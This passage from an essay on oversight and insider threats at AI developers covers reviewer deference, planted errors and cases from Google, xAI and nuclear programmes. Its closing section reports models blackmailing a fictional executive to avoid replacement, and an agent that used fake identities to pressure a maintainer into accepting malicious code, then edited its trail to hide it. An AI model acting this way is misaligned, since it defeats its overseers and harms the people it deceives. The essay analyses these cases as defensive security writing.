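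Experiments give stronger evidence that people defer to automated advice. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%. Experienced radiologists deferred less, but still often, which matters for AI companies that rely on skilled engineers to catch a model's mistakes.

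*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites several studies in which users often accepted incorrect AI recommendations and in which explanations did not reliably help. An explanation can make things worse if it persuades the reviewer to adopt the model's mistaken framing of the problem.

### Making the second check more independent

The most direct remedy is to have the second person judge before seeing the first answer. Two engineers reviewing a change to a model can each read it and record a verdict before seeing the other's. Westbrook and colleagues saw too few independent checks to show whether this works in hospitals, but experimental work on AI advice gives it some support. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that people relied less on wrong advice when the software made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing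 the AI's. The effect was partial, and people liked these designs least. A company that adopts one should expect complaints and attempts to get around it.

Hiding the first verdict does not help if both people rely on the same faulty information, as the signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit did in 2025. Swain and Guttmann illustrate the problem with a man checking his own tax return. If he adds a column of figures twice in the same direction, they assume high dependence between the two attempts, because he is likely to repeat his mistake. If he adds it upwards the second time, they assume low dependence. Waiting a day makes the arithmetic almost independent, but if he misread an ambiguous instruction, he will probably misread it again. A developer could similarly ask one reviewer to read a change and another to test what the changed model does. If both would misunderstand the safety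 policy in the same way, the developer needs a clearer policy or a reviewer with different training.

Planted errors can keep reviewers alert and measure how well the reviewers perform. Airport security software already inserts false images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, partly because people overlook things they rarely see. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Harmful changes to an AI model are presumably rare too, so its reviewers face the harder version of the task.

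In the hospital simulation *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff typically spotted or avoided six of eight planted hazards but completed only one of seven items on the double-check list. Only 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband did not match the record. A hospital that looked only at completed paperwork might miss such a gap, since *Nurses’ Adherence to Double-Checking* warns that a documented check may not have been independent or attentive.

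A company could also plant errors to measure dependence instead of borrowing the handbook's values. Suppose it plants 200 bad changes, the first reviewer misses 20, and the second misses 12 of those 20. Suppose also that the second reviewer misses 10% of bad changes when he works alone. If the reviewers' errors were independent, he would be expected to miss about two of the 20. Yang and Park's method gives *d* = (12/20 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.56, slightly worse than high dependence. The company would need many tests to support a strong claim, because a reviewer who catches 30 out of 30 planted errors could still plausibly miss almost one in ten. Showing a miss rate below one in 100 would take about 300 tests without a miss.

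Planted errors have two drawbacks. Someone must make sure each one is removed before it takes effect. Staff who are used to tests may also dismiss a real problem as another test, much as OpenAI's on-call responders attributed a real warning to a test on 27 June 2026.

Limiting reviewers' workload addresses a different cause of poor checking. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double-Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers to double-checking. These findings explain why people skip or rush checks, but not how many reviews a person can do well in a day. A developer would have to find its own limit, perhaps by seeing when reviewers begin to miss more of the errors planted to test them.

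A company can also ask for fewer reviews. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest automating low-risk actions, requiring a person's confirmation for medium-risk ones and reserving independent verification for high-risk ones. They also recommend that reviewers of important decisions justify their choice in their own words, but they did not test the effect of this. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that running Claude Code in a sandbox reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use, because the agent could act freely within set boundaries. The remaining requests may get more attention, but the company then relies more on someone having set up the sandbox correctly.

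Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies people by comparing faces from a camera with a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it may be absent in some of the cases where a false match would do most harm.

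The word "separately" suggests that a second person's countersignature alone does not meet the requirement. But the article does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's conclusion, and the Act's introductory text allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. Both may also be looking at the same pair of photographs, which the software selected because the faces look alike. A resemblance that fools the first person has a good chance of fooling the second. An organisation could make the second check more independent by showing the second person several similar faces without marking the software's choice, or by requiring evidence other than the face, such as where the person was at the time.

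## How people with permission misuse their access

A second reviewer can catch a harmful change only if he sees it. An employee who wants to cause harm, or who thinks the rules needn't apply to her this once, may skip the review and make the change with access her employer gave her for other work.

Access rules do little to stop misuse by people who have permission, because a login doesn't show why someone wants a file. An engineer's request to open a confidential design looks the same whether she is fixing a fault or copying the design for a competitor. She also knows things that an outside attacker would have to find out, such as where the valuable files are and who reads the logs.

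Insiders, including contractors and suppliers' staff, can misuse their access by sharing it with others, changing the system or taking information. AI companies have reported cases of all three.

### The contractor and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model in April 2026, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered it to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organisations, so they could test and secure their own systems.

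A small group in a private online forum reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model on the day its restricted release was announced. Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April, citing a person familiar with the matter who provided screenshots and a live demonstration. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Information from an earlier data breach at another company helped them work out where to find the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they still had access when Bloomberg published.

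Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment. It had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the supplier or affected its own systems. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

If this version of events is right, other people were using a login meant for one person. The login may also have given access to more than the contractor's job required, since the group had to work out where the model was. In that case, least privilege would have helped, because a login limited to the contractor's assigned models would not have worked for any others. But if the contractor's job included evaluating Mythos, the login needed that access, and Anthropic or the contractor would have had to notice that the wrong people were using it.

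The group reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks to escape notice. This limited the harm, but it shows that monitoring only for dangerous requests can miss unauthorised users who make harmless ones. A developer also needs to look for signs that several people are sharing an account, such as use from unexpected places.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that a leak was "bound to happen". His prediction is plausible even if nearly all of them were trustworthy. If 5,000 people have access and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of sharing it during a year, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. With 500 people, it is about 5%. A developer that counts only its customers' employees will underestimate the risk, since Anthropic's reported leak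 came through an evaluator.

### RUSI's proposals for outside evaluators

Developers still need to let outside evaluators in, because independent tests can find dangers that a company's own staff miss. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commits its signatories to giving external evaluators sufficient access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) propose a way to manage the risk. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. It appeared in May 2026 but draws mainly on workshops held the previous autumn, before the Mythos case.

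The framework has three levels of access. At the lowest level, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers. At the middle level, the evaluator may see some of the model's internal workings or train it further on chosen data. The highest level includes the weights and the training data. Hurel and colleagues rate how severe each of seven security risks would be for different types of access. They match the risks with technical, procedural or contractual measures, and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should carry them out. The measures follow principles such as least privilege, time limits and assuming a breach will happen.

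Time limits address what the framework calls "access persistence", where an evaluator's access still works after the authorised period. They would not have protected Mythos, because the group got in on the first day. Assigning responsibility is more promising. The contractor knew which of its staff should be using the login, while Anthropic was better placed to see how the model was being used. Unless a contract specifies who compares this information, each company can assume the other is doing it.

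The three levels fit a model like Mythos poorly. They rank access by how much of the model's inner workings an evaluator can see, so asking it questions counts as the lowest level. But Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what people could do by asking it questions. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that seemingly low-risk access can enable more serious exploitation. A developer using their framework should probably consider what the model can do before deciding that any level is safe.

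Anthropic could still cancel the login. Meta lost control of its LLaMA model entirely in 2023, when the full model, including its weights, appeared on a public file-sharing network after the company had shared it with approved researchers.

### Unauthorised changes to Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, also answers questions on his social network, X. Anyone who can edit Grok's system prompt can change what it tells a very large number of people without altering the model weights.

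In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had thought the change would help and had made it without asking anyone. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. The company reversed the change after users pointed it out.

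On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, telling Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company admitted that the change had bypassed its code review. It promised to add more checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish the prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It didn't name the person or explain how they had avoided the review.

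The promise to block unreviewed changes is the most important of these because it doesn't depend on employees choosing to follow the rule. It also helps when staff mean well. If Babuschkin was right about the February change, the employee thought it was an improvement, and a compulsory review would have given a colleague the chance to disagree. But companies often want a way to skip review in an emergency, when a bad prompt is live and the reviewers are asleep. An emergency account that could only restore an earlier approved prompt would meet most of that need and would be much less useful to someone who wanted to write a new prompt.

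Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for bad changes, as users did in February. However, they must trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and they may see a change only after it has taken effect. The monitoring team may also see a change only after it has taken effect, but it can act faster. One change was made at 3:15 in the morning, which is a good reason to have such a team.

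None of these measures stops a bad change that the company itself approves. In July 2025, Grok posted praise of Hitler, and xAI blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours but did not call it unauthorised. An organisation's leaders can also order a change and approve it themselves.

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of AI models in a research project. Online rumours put the damage at more than 8,000 processors and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated and said the interference had not affected its commercial products or large language models. It later sued the intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company's account is one side's accusation in a dispute, and it gives outsiders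 little means of checking how much damage occurred.

Sabotage of training can be harder to notice than a bad system prompt. Grok's users could see that its answers were strange, but researchers expect many experiments to fail and may spend weeks looking for their own mistakes. Least privilege offers some protection, because an intern needs to run his own experiments but rarely needs to alter anyone else's. A record of who changed what also helps if the people it covers can't edit it. Revoking access can stop further interference, but the team must still find out which results are unreliable and repeat that work.

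### The Google engineer

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019, and he worked on the data-centre systems that the company uses to train and run AI models. In March 2024, federal prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets, and they later added charges of economic espionage. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of both in January 2026.

When the Justice Department announced the original charges, it said Ding had taken more than 500 confidential files while secretly working with two companies based in China, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *Google Engineer Charged With Sending AI Secrets to China* (2024). The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm* reports that he moved the files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, using a method that avoided immediate detection. Within weeks of the first uploads, one of the companies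 offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. He founded the other company, and prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either one.

Five hundred files in a year is only about ten a week. If Ding spread the uploads evenly, an alarm for unusually large transfers would have had little to detect on any one day. Checking totals over several months would have been more useful, as would blocking confidential files from reaching personal accounts. Least privilege could have reduced what he was able to take, but he would still have had access to some of this information because he needed it for his job.

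Google's records of the uploads helped establish what had happened, but for more than a year they did not lead anyone to stop it. According to the indictment, Google searched the records and found the earlier uploads only after learning that Ding had presented himself as the head of a startup at an investor conference in Beijing in November 2023. He had told investors there that they "just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, The Spokesman-Review reports.

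The indictment also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office in the United States while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. Google's badge records could reliably show where Ding was only if his colleagues refused to scan his badge for him.

### The charge against an OpenAI engineer

The OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations and faces up to five years in prison, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. No court has decided whether he did it.

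A criminal complaint alleges that an OpenAI employee hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on about 28 September 2026. Employees found it two days later. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* adds that he had asked an internal productivity tool about meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of executives' meetings. On 5 October he allegedly went back to the room and looked behind the television. That day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found a similar recorder.

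*Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the room had no security camera when the recorder was placed there, but other cameras showed the employee nearby on nearly a dozen occasions in September. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

In later filings, prosecutors alleged that he had photographs of recording equipment in other meeting rooms and was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His lawyers have disputed some of the suspicions, saying that electronic devices found at his home monitored heat, water use and the family cat's litter box, according to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording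 device in office denied bail*. A judge denied him bail on 19 October, but he was later released on a $1 million bond. On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December.

If the allegations are true, the engineer used his permission to walk around the building, and strict controls on the weights and source code would not have stopped the recorder. Executives may say things in a meeting that they would never put in a file, so a company needs to check its meeting rooms as well as its computers.

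Employees may ask an internal tool ordinary questions, such as how many people a meeting room holds or when it is free. But if the tool can search the whole company's calendars, it may also let an engineer piece together an executive's movements in minutes. The tool should therefore answer each employee using only the information that employee is allowed to see, and the company may need to narrow those permissions before making everything so easy to search.

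### Bunn and Sagan's lessons from older cases

Nuclear facilities, armies and intelligence agencies have dealt with insider threats for much longer than AI companies have. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), written for nuclear security managers, draws ten lessons from these organizations' mistakes.

Managers should not assume that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations, or that background checks will prevent them. Colleagues may not act on warning signs, insiders may conspire, and staff may not follow the security rules. Insiders also know the protections, and people can do great damage without meaning to. Managers should use more than one protection, pay attention to unhappy employees, and prepare to limit damage as well as prevent it.

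#### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people contracted anthrax, and five died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory, who died in 2008 before he could stand trial. Bunn and Sagan accept the FBI's conclusion as the best available explanation.

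On their account, Ivins probably didn't intend to kill anyone. He wanted to renew interest in the threat of anthrax, which would bring attention and money to his field and make a vaccine he had worked on seem more important. The letters praised Allah, but he had no sympathy for al-Qaeda. A check for links with terrorists would have found none, and his expertise was a reason to trust him with the spores.

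Bunn and Sagan conclude that screening staff for loyalty isn't enough, because it misses people with terrible judgement who think they are serving a good cause. An AI researcher who passed every loyalty test might leak a model to prove that the company's security is poor, or disable a safeguard to show that managers are ignoring a danger. A two-person rule would be more useful, since a colleague who shared the worry might still refuse to go along with the plan.

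#### Robert Hanssen and the FBI's own records

Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI analyst who was convicted of espionage in 2001, worked in the part of the bureau that looked for spies. He searched for his own name in an FBI database to see whether anyone was investigating him. He also avoided transfers that would have required a lie-detector test.

People who run a monitoring system need someone else to monitor them. At an AI developer, the engineer who maintains the access logs should not be able to delete entries about herself or see that investigators have opened a case on her. This form of separation of duties takes little effort if the company sets it up before it suspects anyone.

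#### The detector that was off on Thursdays

Bunn once visited a Russian nuclear institute where staff leaving a vault of weapons-grade material had to pass through an American radiation detector and a less sensitive Russian one. Staff switched off the American detector on Thursdays because work in the building next door released enough radiation to set it off, so everyone who worked there could know that Thursday was the best day for a theft.

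A planned gap in protection, like OpenAI's decision to run cybersecurity tests without its filters, is more dangerous when insiders know when it will happen. At the institute, a guard could have covered the Thursday gap by searching people by hand.

#### The guards who killed Indira Gandhi

Two of the Indian prime minister's bodyguards conspired to assassinate her in October 1984. After she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in June, officials suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter. She refused because removing people from one community would contradict her claim to be secular. The officer in charge of her security later admitted that his team had prepared for an attack from outside and hadn't considered one from within the house.

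Bunn and Sagan criticise leaders who overrule security staff for personal or political reasons, but Gandhi's objection deserves more sympathy because the proposal would have treated every Sikh guard as a suspect. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it responded to the Google and OpenAI cases by distrusting foreign engineers. Distrusting foreigners also would not have caught Ivins or Hanssen, who were both Americans.

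The assassination also shows that a two-person rule does not work if both people are in the plot. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which about 10% of insider crimes involved more than one insider. A two-person rule would not necessarily stop the other 90%, because some of those lone insiders might have found a partner if they had needed one.

### What failures alone can show

Bunn and Sagan chose their cases because something went badly wrong, and they say that serious insider problems are relatively rare. Such cases can refute a claim that something never happens. Hanssen's case alone shows that an investigator may use the investigation system to protect himself. The cases can also show in detail how a protection failed, which helps other organisations look for the same weakness.

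Collections of insider cases can't show how often insiders misuse access, because they leave out the organisations where nothing happened. They are also poor evidence about which practices lead to misuse. Suppose every company with a serious leak had skipped background checks on contractors. If most companies without leaks had skipped them too, the missing checks might have little to do with the leaks.

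One study of sabotage by insiders found that 97% of the saboteurs had worried colleagues or supervisors beforehand. Saboteurs are still hard to pick out early, because harmless employees can worry their colleagues too. If a company has 10,000 employees, one of them a future saboteur, and 5% of the harmless employees worry their colleagues at some point, about 500 innocent people would come to attention along with the saboteur. The warning signs would justify a conversation or a closer look at someone's access, but treating all 500 as suspects would create many of the unhappy employees that Bunn and Sagan warn about.

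Their claim about nuclear theft has a broader basis, since insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. This is good evidence that insiders matter a great deal in such thefts, but it doesn't show what share of insiders steal.

The AI cases are also a biased sample, since most became public because someone outside the normal controls noticed something. Users read Grok's prompt, a source went to Bloomberg, and Google learned about a conference in Beijing. Companies may have caught other insiders early and never announced it, in which case the public record makes their controls look worse than they are. Other insiders may never have been caught, which would make the controls look better than they are. Nobody can tell from these cases which group is larger.

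### Insiders in security standards

RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the strongest attackers a developer could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 covers cybercrime groups and explicitly includes insiders. Level 4 covers routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 covers those states' highest-priority operations. Levels 4 and 5 also involve insiders, because a state can recruit an employee or get its own agent hired.

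RAND recommends keeping copies of the weights in a small number of tightly controlled systems, letting fewer people use them and running a programme to detect insider threats. RAND's security levels rest on expert judgement, so level 3 does not correspond to a measured probability of stopping a disloyal engineer. But a company that uses the levels has to say whether its security claims cover its own staff.

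Anthropic's security standard covers threats from only some people with authorized access. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company amended the standard to exclude threats from anyone who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the model weights. It called these people "sophisticated insiders" because of their access, regardless of their skill.

Anthropic's general reason for leaving groups such as state programmes outside the standard was that the model should not add much to the harm they could already do. That argument is weaker for an employee, who may have no means of causing mass harm herself but could give the weights to someone for whom they would make a large difference.

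There is a reasonable case for stating the exclusion openly. A determined person who handles the weights every day is very difficult to stop, and a company that promised to do so might be promising more than it could deliver. Anthropic also kept its two-person rule for these employees.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected in 2025 that Anthropic had quietly lowered its requirement just before having to meet it. Anthropic had presented the change as minor, but Greenblatt pointed out that outsiders didn't know how many employees could get this access, and he guessed that a large fraction might. He also doubted that the company could protect the weights from criminal groups, as the standard still required, without protecting them from these employees. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, which gives them the employee's access.

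## How a reliable key holder can later be deceived, pressured or won over

A background check describes a person on the day of the check, but that person may hold a key for years afterwards. In that time he may start drinking, run short of money or come to trust someone who wants to use him. Someone may also try to recruit him, as prosecutors allege a member of the Saudi royal family was doing with the OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026. Even a key holder who stays honest and careful can believe a convincing lie.

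### Repeated checks on nuclear weapons staff

The US military keeps checking people who work with nuclear weapons for as long as they do that work. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) describes the military's Personnel Reliability Program as it operated then. Candidates needed a security clearance and went through a background investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of their personnel files and an interview. Their superiors could later remove them from nuclear duty for alcohol or drug abuse, negligence, serious crime, erratic behaviour or a poor attitude.

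The military removed thousands of people every year. The table gives the first and last years in Abrams' data and the years with the highest and lowest removal rates.

| Year | People in the program | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 (highest rate) | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1986 (lowest rate) | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

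Over the 16 years, an average of about 4% of certified people lost their certification each year. If everyone faced that same risk each year, about 18 in every 100 people who passed the first screening would have lost their certification within five years, and an organisation that screened people only once would have kept all 18.

Drug abuse was the most common cause, accounting for 30% of removals. Abrams thinks the rate fell in the 1980s mainly because the military introduced drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy in 1981. He found no evidence that supervisors had stopped looking, which could also lower the rate.

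Abrams also concludes that at least 1,900 unstable people were serving at any one time, because the military removed that many in 1990. But a yearly total doesn't show how many were serving at once. If each person's problem had gone unnoticed for a month, only about 160 of them would have been serving on a given day. The 1,900 also leaves out everyone whose problem nobody noticed, so the true number could be higher or lower than his estimate.

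The reviews missed some dangerous people. In July 1989 and January 1990, two missile technicians from submarines based at Bangor, in Washington State, committed murders. Both were certified, and recent reviews had found nothing wrong. The Navy later learned that one had been known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered gun and claim to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. Repeated checks work best on problems that leave a record, such as a failed drug test or a conviction, and much less well when they depend on a colleague speaking up.

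They also depend on a manager being willing to act. The local commander, not a doctor, made the final decision, and enforcing the rules strictly could leave the commander short of staff. An AI company would have the same problem if the only person who understood how it stored its model weights seemed unwell.

AI companies can't simply copy a military programme, since they have less power over their employees and less right to pry into their lives. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists vetting adapted to sensitive AI work as a priority for the field, though the industry and government leaders consulted for the paper did not rank vetting among the ten most important.

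### Cheating at Malmstrom

In 2013, investigators looking into drug use in the US Air Force found test answers on the phones of nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The officers had been cheating on tests of whether they knew how to do their job, which was to launch the missiles if ordered to. According to *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* (Harper, 2014), the inquiry eventually implicated about half of the base's launch officers.

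Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up* reports that 100 officers faced allegations, which were unsubstantiated for nine of them. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* describes what 79 of them did. Seventy-one sent or received answers or other test information, three asked for it without success, and five knew about the cheating and did not report it.

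A system that relies on colleagues to report each other can't work well when so many of them are taking part in the cheating. ABC News' *9 Air Force Commanders Fired for Cheating Scandal* (2014) reports that the Air Force removed nine commanders, mainly because they were unaware of it.

Nothing suggests that any of the officers who cheated on the test would have misused a missile. Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, said they had cheated because they felt driven to score 100%, not because they would otherwise have failed. If she was right, most of them were ordinary officers responding to a bad incentive, and closer scrutiny of each officer's character would have achieved little. The Air Force seems to have partly agreed. Flathead Beacon reported that it announced programmes to address low morale and weak management as well as to reinforce integrity.

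### The calls to Twitter's staff

In July 2020 a group led by a 17-year-old took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and other famous people. New York State's Department of Financial Services found no evidence that any Twitter employee had knowingly helped.

The group telephoned employees, claimed to be from Twitter's IT help desk and offered to fix a problem with remote access. According to TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure*, this was believable because Twitter's staff had switched to working from home, where such problems were common, and the callers used personal information about the employees to seem genuine. The callers sent employees to a copy of the company's login page. Some entered their passwords there and then approved the additional security check, which was meant to protect them if someone stole a password. Cooley (2020),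 in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial*, says four employees gave up their credentials.

The first employee the attackers fooled had no access to the tools for managing users' accounts, so least privilege worked as intended, but it wasn't enough. According to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020), the attackers used their early access to learn about the company's processes, which helped them target employees who did have the tools. They then went after 130 accounts and tweeted from 45 of them, promising to double any bitcoin that people sent, and collected more than $118,000.

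Some employees found the calls suspicious and reported them to Twitter's fraud team. TechTarget notes that the regulator did not specify what the team did next. One employee's refusal protects the others only if somebody warns them or restricts the tools before the callers reach someone more trusting.

The regulator also criticised Twitter for weak access controls and for having no chief information security officer. Twitter has since appointed one and tightened its controls, according to CyberScoop's *New York regulator faults Twitter for lax security measures*.

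### Employees hired under a false identity

An outsider can become a key holder instead of deceiving one. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains people to recognise scams, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a remote software engineer. He had passed four video interviews, and a background check found nothing because he was using an American's stolen identity.

KnowBe4 noticed malicious software starting to load on the new employee's company laptop and cut the machine off the same day. The company said it lost no data, partly because new employees start with very limited access.

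In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. She kept the companies' laptops at her home so that the workers seemed to be logging in from the United States. Most such workers are probably after the salary, but a few have stolen data and demanded money for it.

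Repeated reviews would eventually catch some of these people, but a better interview would help little because many of them can do the job. The missing step is to confirm that the person on the screen is the person in the records. An employer could do this by requiring new employees to collect their laptops in person and show identity documents, at least for jobs that involve model weights or system prompts.

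Scammers also target genuine employees with fake job offers. The Ronin cryptocurrency theft of 2022 reportedly began with one.

### How a stranger gained control of XZ Utils

The callers at Twitter needed trust for a few minutes. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning it.

XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, and most versions of the Linux operating system include it. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it and decided which changes to accept. Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements in late 2021.

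In spring 2022 other people appeared on the project's mailing list and complained that Collin was too slow. One wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He added that Jia Tan had been helping him and might take a bigger role. Another correspondent sympathized about his health, then suggested that he hand the project over.

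By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly and publish new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden back door, which could have given its maker control of a very large number of computers. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The complainers left almost no trace anywhere else, so many investigators suspect they were part of the same operation, but this is also unproven.

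The discovery was mostly luck. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing unrelated software when he noticed that logging in to his machine took about half a second longer than it should. He investigated and published a warning on 29 March 2024. By then the back door had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most organisations run.

Collin is hard to blame for trusting Jia Tan. He had watched Tan do good work for over a year, which is more evidence than most employers have when they hire someone. Free software depends on help from strangers, and nearly all of them are honest. But good work doesn't prove honesty, because an impostor who wants access has every reason to do it too. The pressure from complainers worked partly because Collin was tired and alone. A second established maintainer could have told them to wait.

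### Persuasion by AI systems

An AI system could also try to win over the people who oversee it, or someone could use one to persuade a key holder. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) concluded that AI-generated content could influence people as effectively as human writing in experiments. Later evidence suggests that AI is more persuasive than humans in text conversations.

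*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI.

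AI systems moved people's ratings about 13 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did. By the same measure, ordinary people recruited online moved ratings 4.7 points and professional canvassers 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. After 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, they moved ratings 9.7 points, still about four fewer than the AI.

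In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. Accuracy mattered surprisingly little. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up.

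#### What this means for a trained key holder

These numbers, including the 13-point shift on an opinion scale, do not measure the chance that an AI could talk an engineer into approving a harmful change. The participants were under no rule to hold their position, nobody would suffer if they gave it up, and the largest sacrifice in the experiments was £1. A reviewer at an AI company has training and a written policy to follow, and could lose their job.

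The finding about false claims is more worrying, because reviewers often rely on a model's explanation of its own work. A reviewer may not have time to check every claim in a long, fluent case for a change, and his sense of whether it is honest is apparently unreliable. A company could require the model to keep its case short and have the reviewer check each claim against the code or the test results. The experiment with brief, slow replies gives this some support, but slowing the AI only reduced its persuasiveness to that of a very good human persuader, who can also be dangerous.

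Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who responded and had discussed politics five to ten months earlier, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations in the fourth experiment. These results ease the worry that a single conversation could permanently change someone's loyalties. They are less reassuring about approvals, which take effect immediately, or about employees who talk to a model every working day. The study did not test the effect of repeated conversations.

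### An agent that pressured a maintainer

In staged tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers often blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Anthropic has since reported that its newer models rarely or never do this in such tests, but one of those newer models pressured a real person in July 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge. It deliberately allowed them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

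In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

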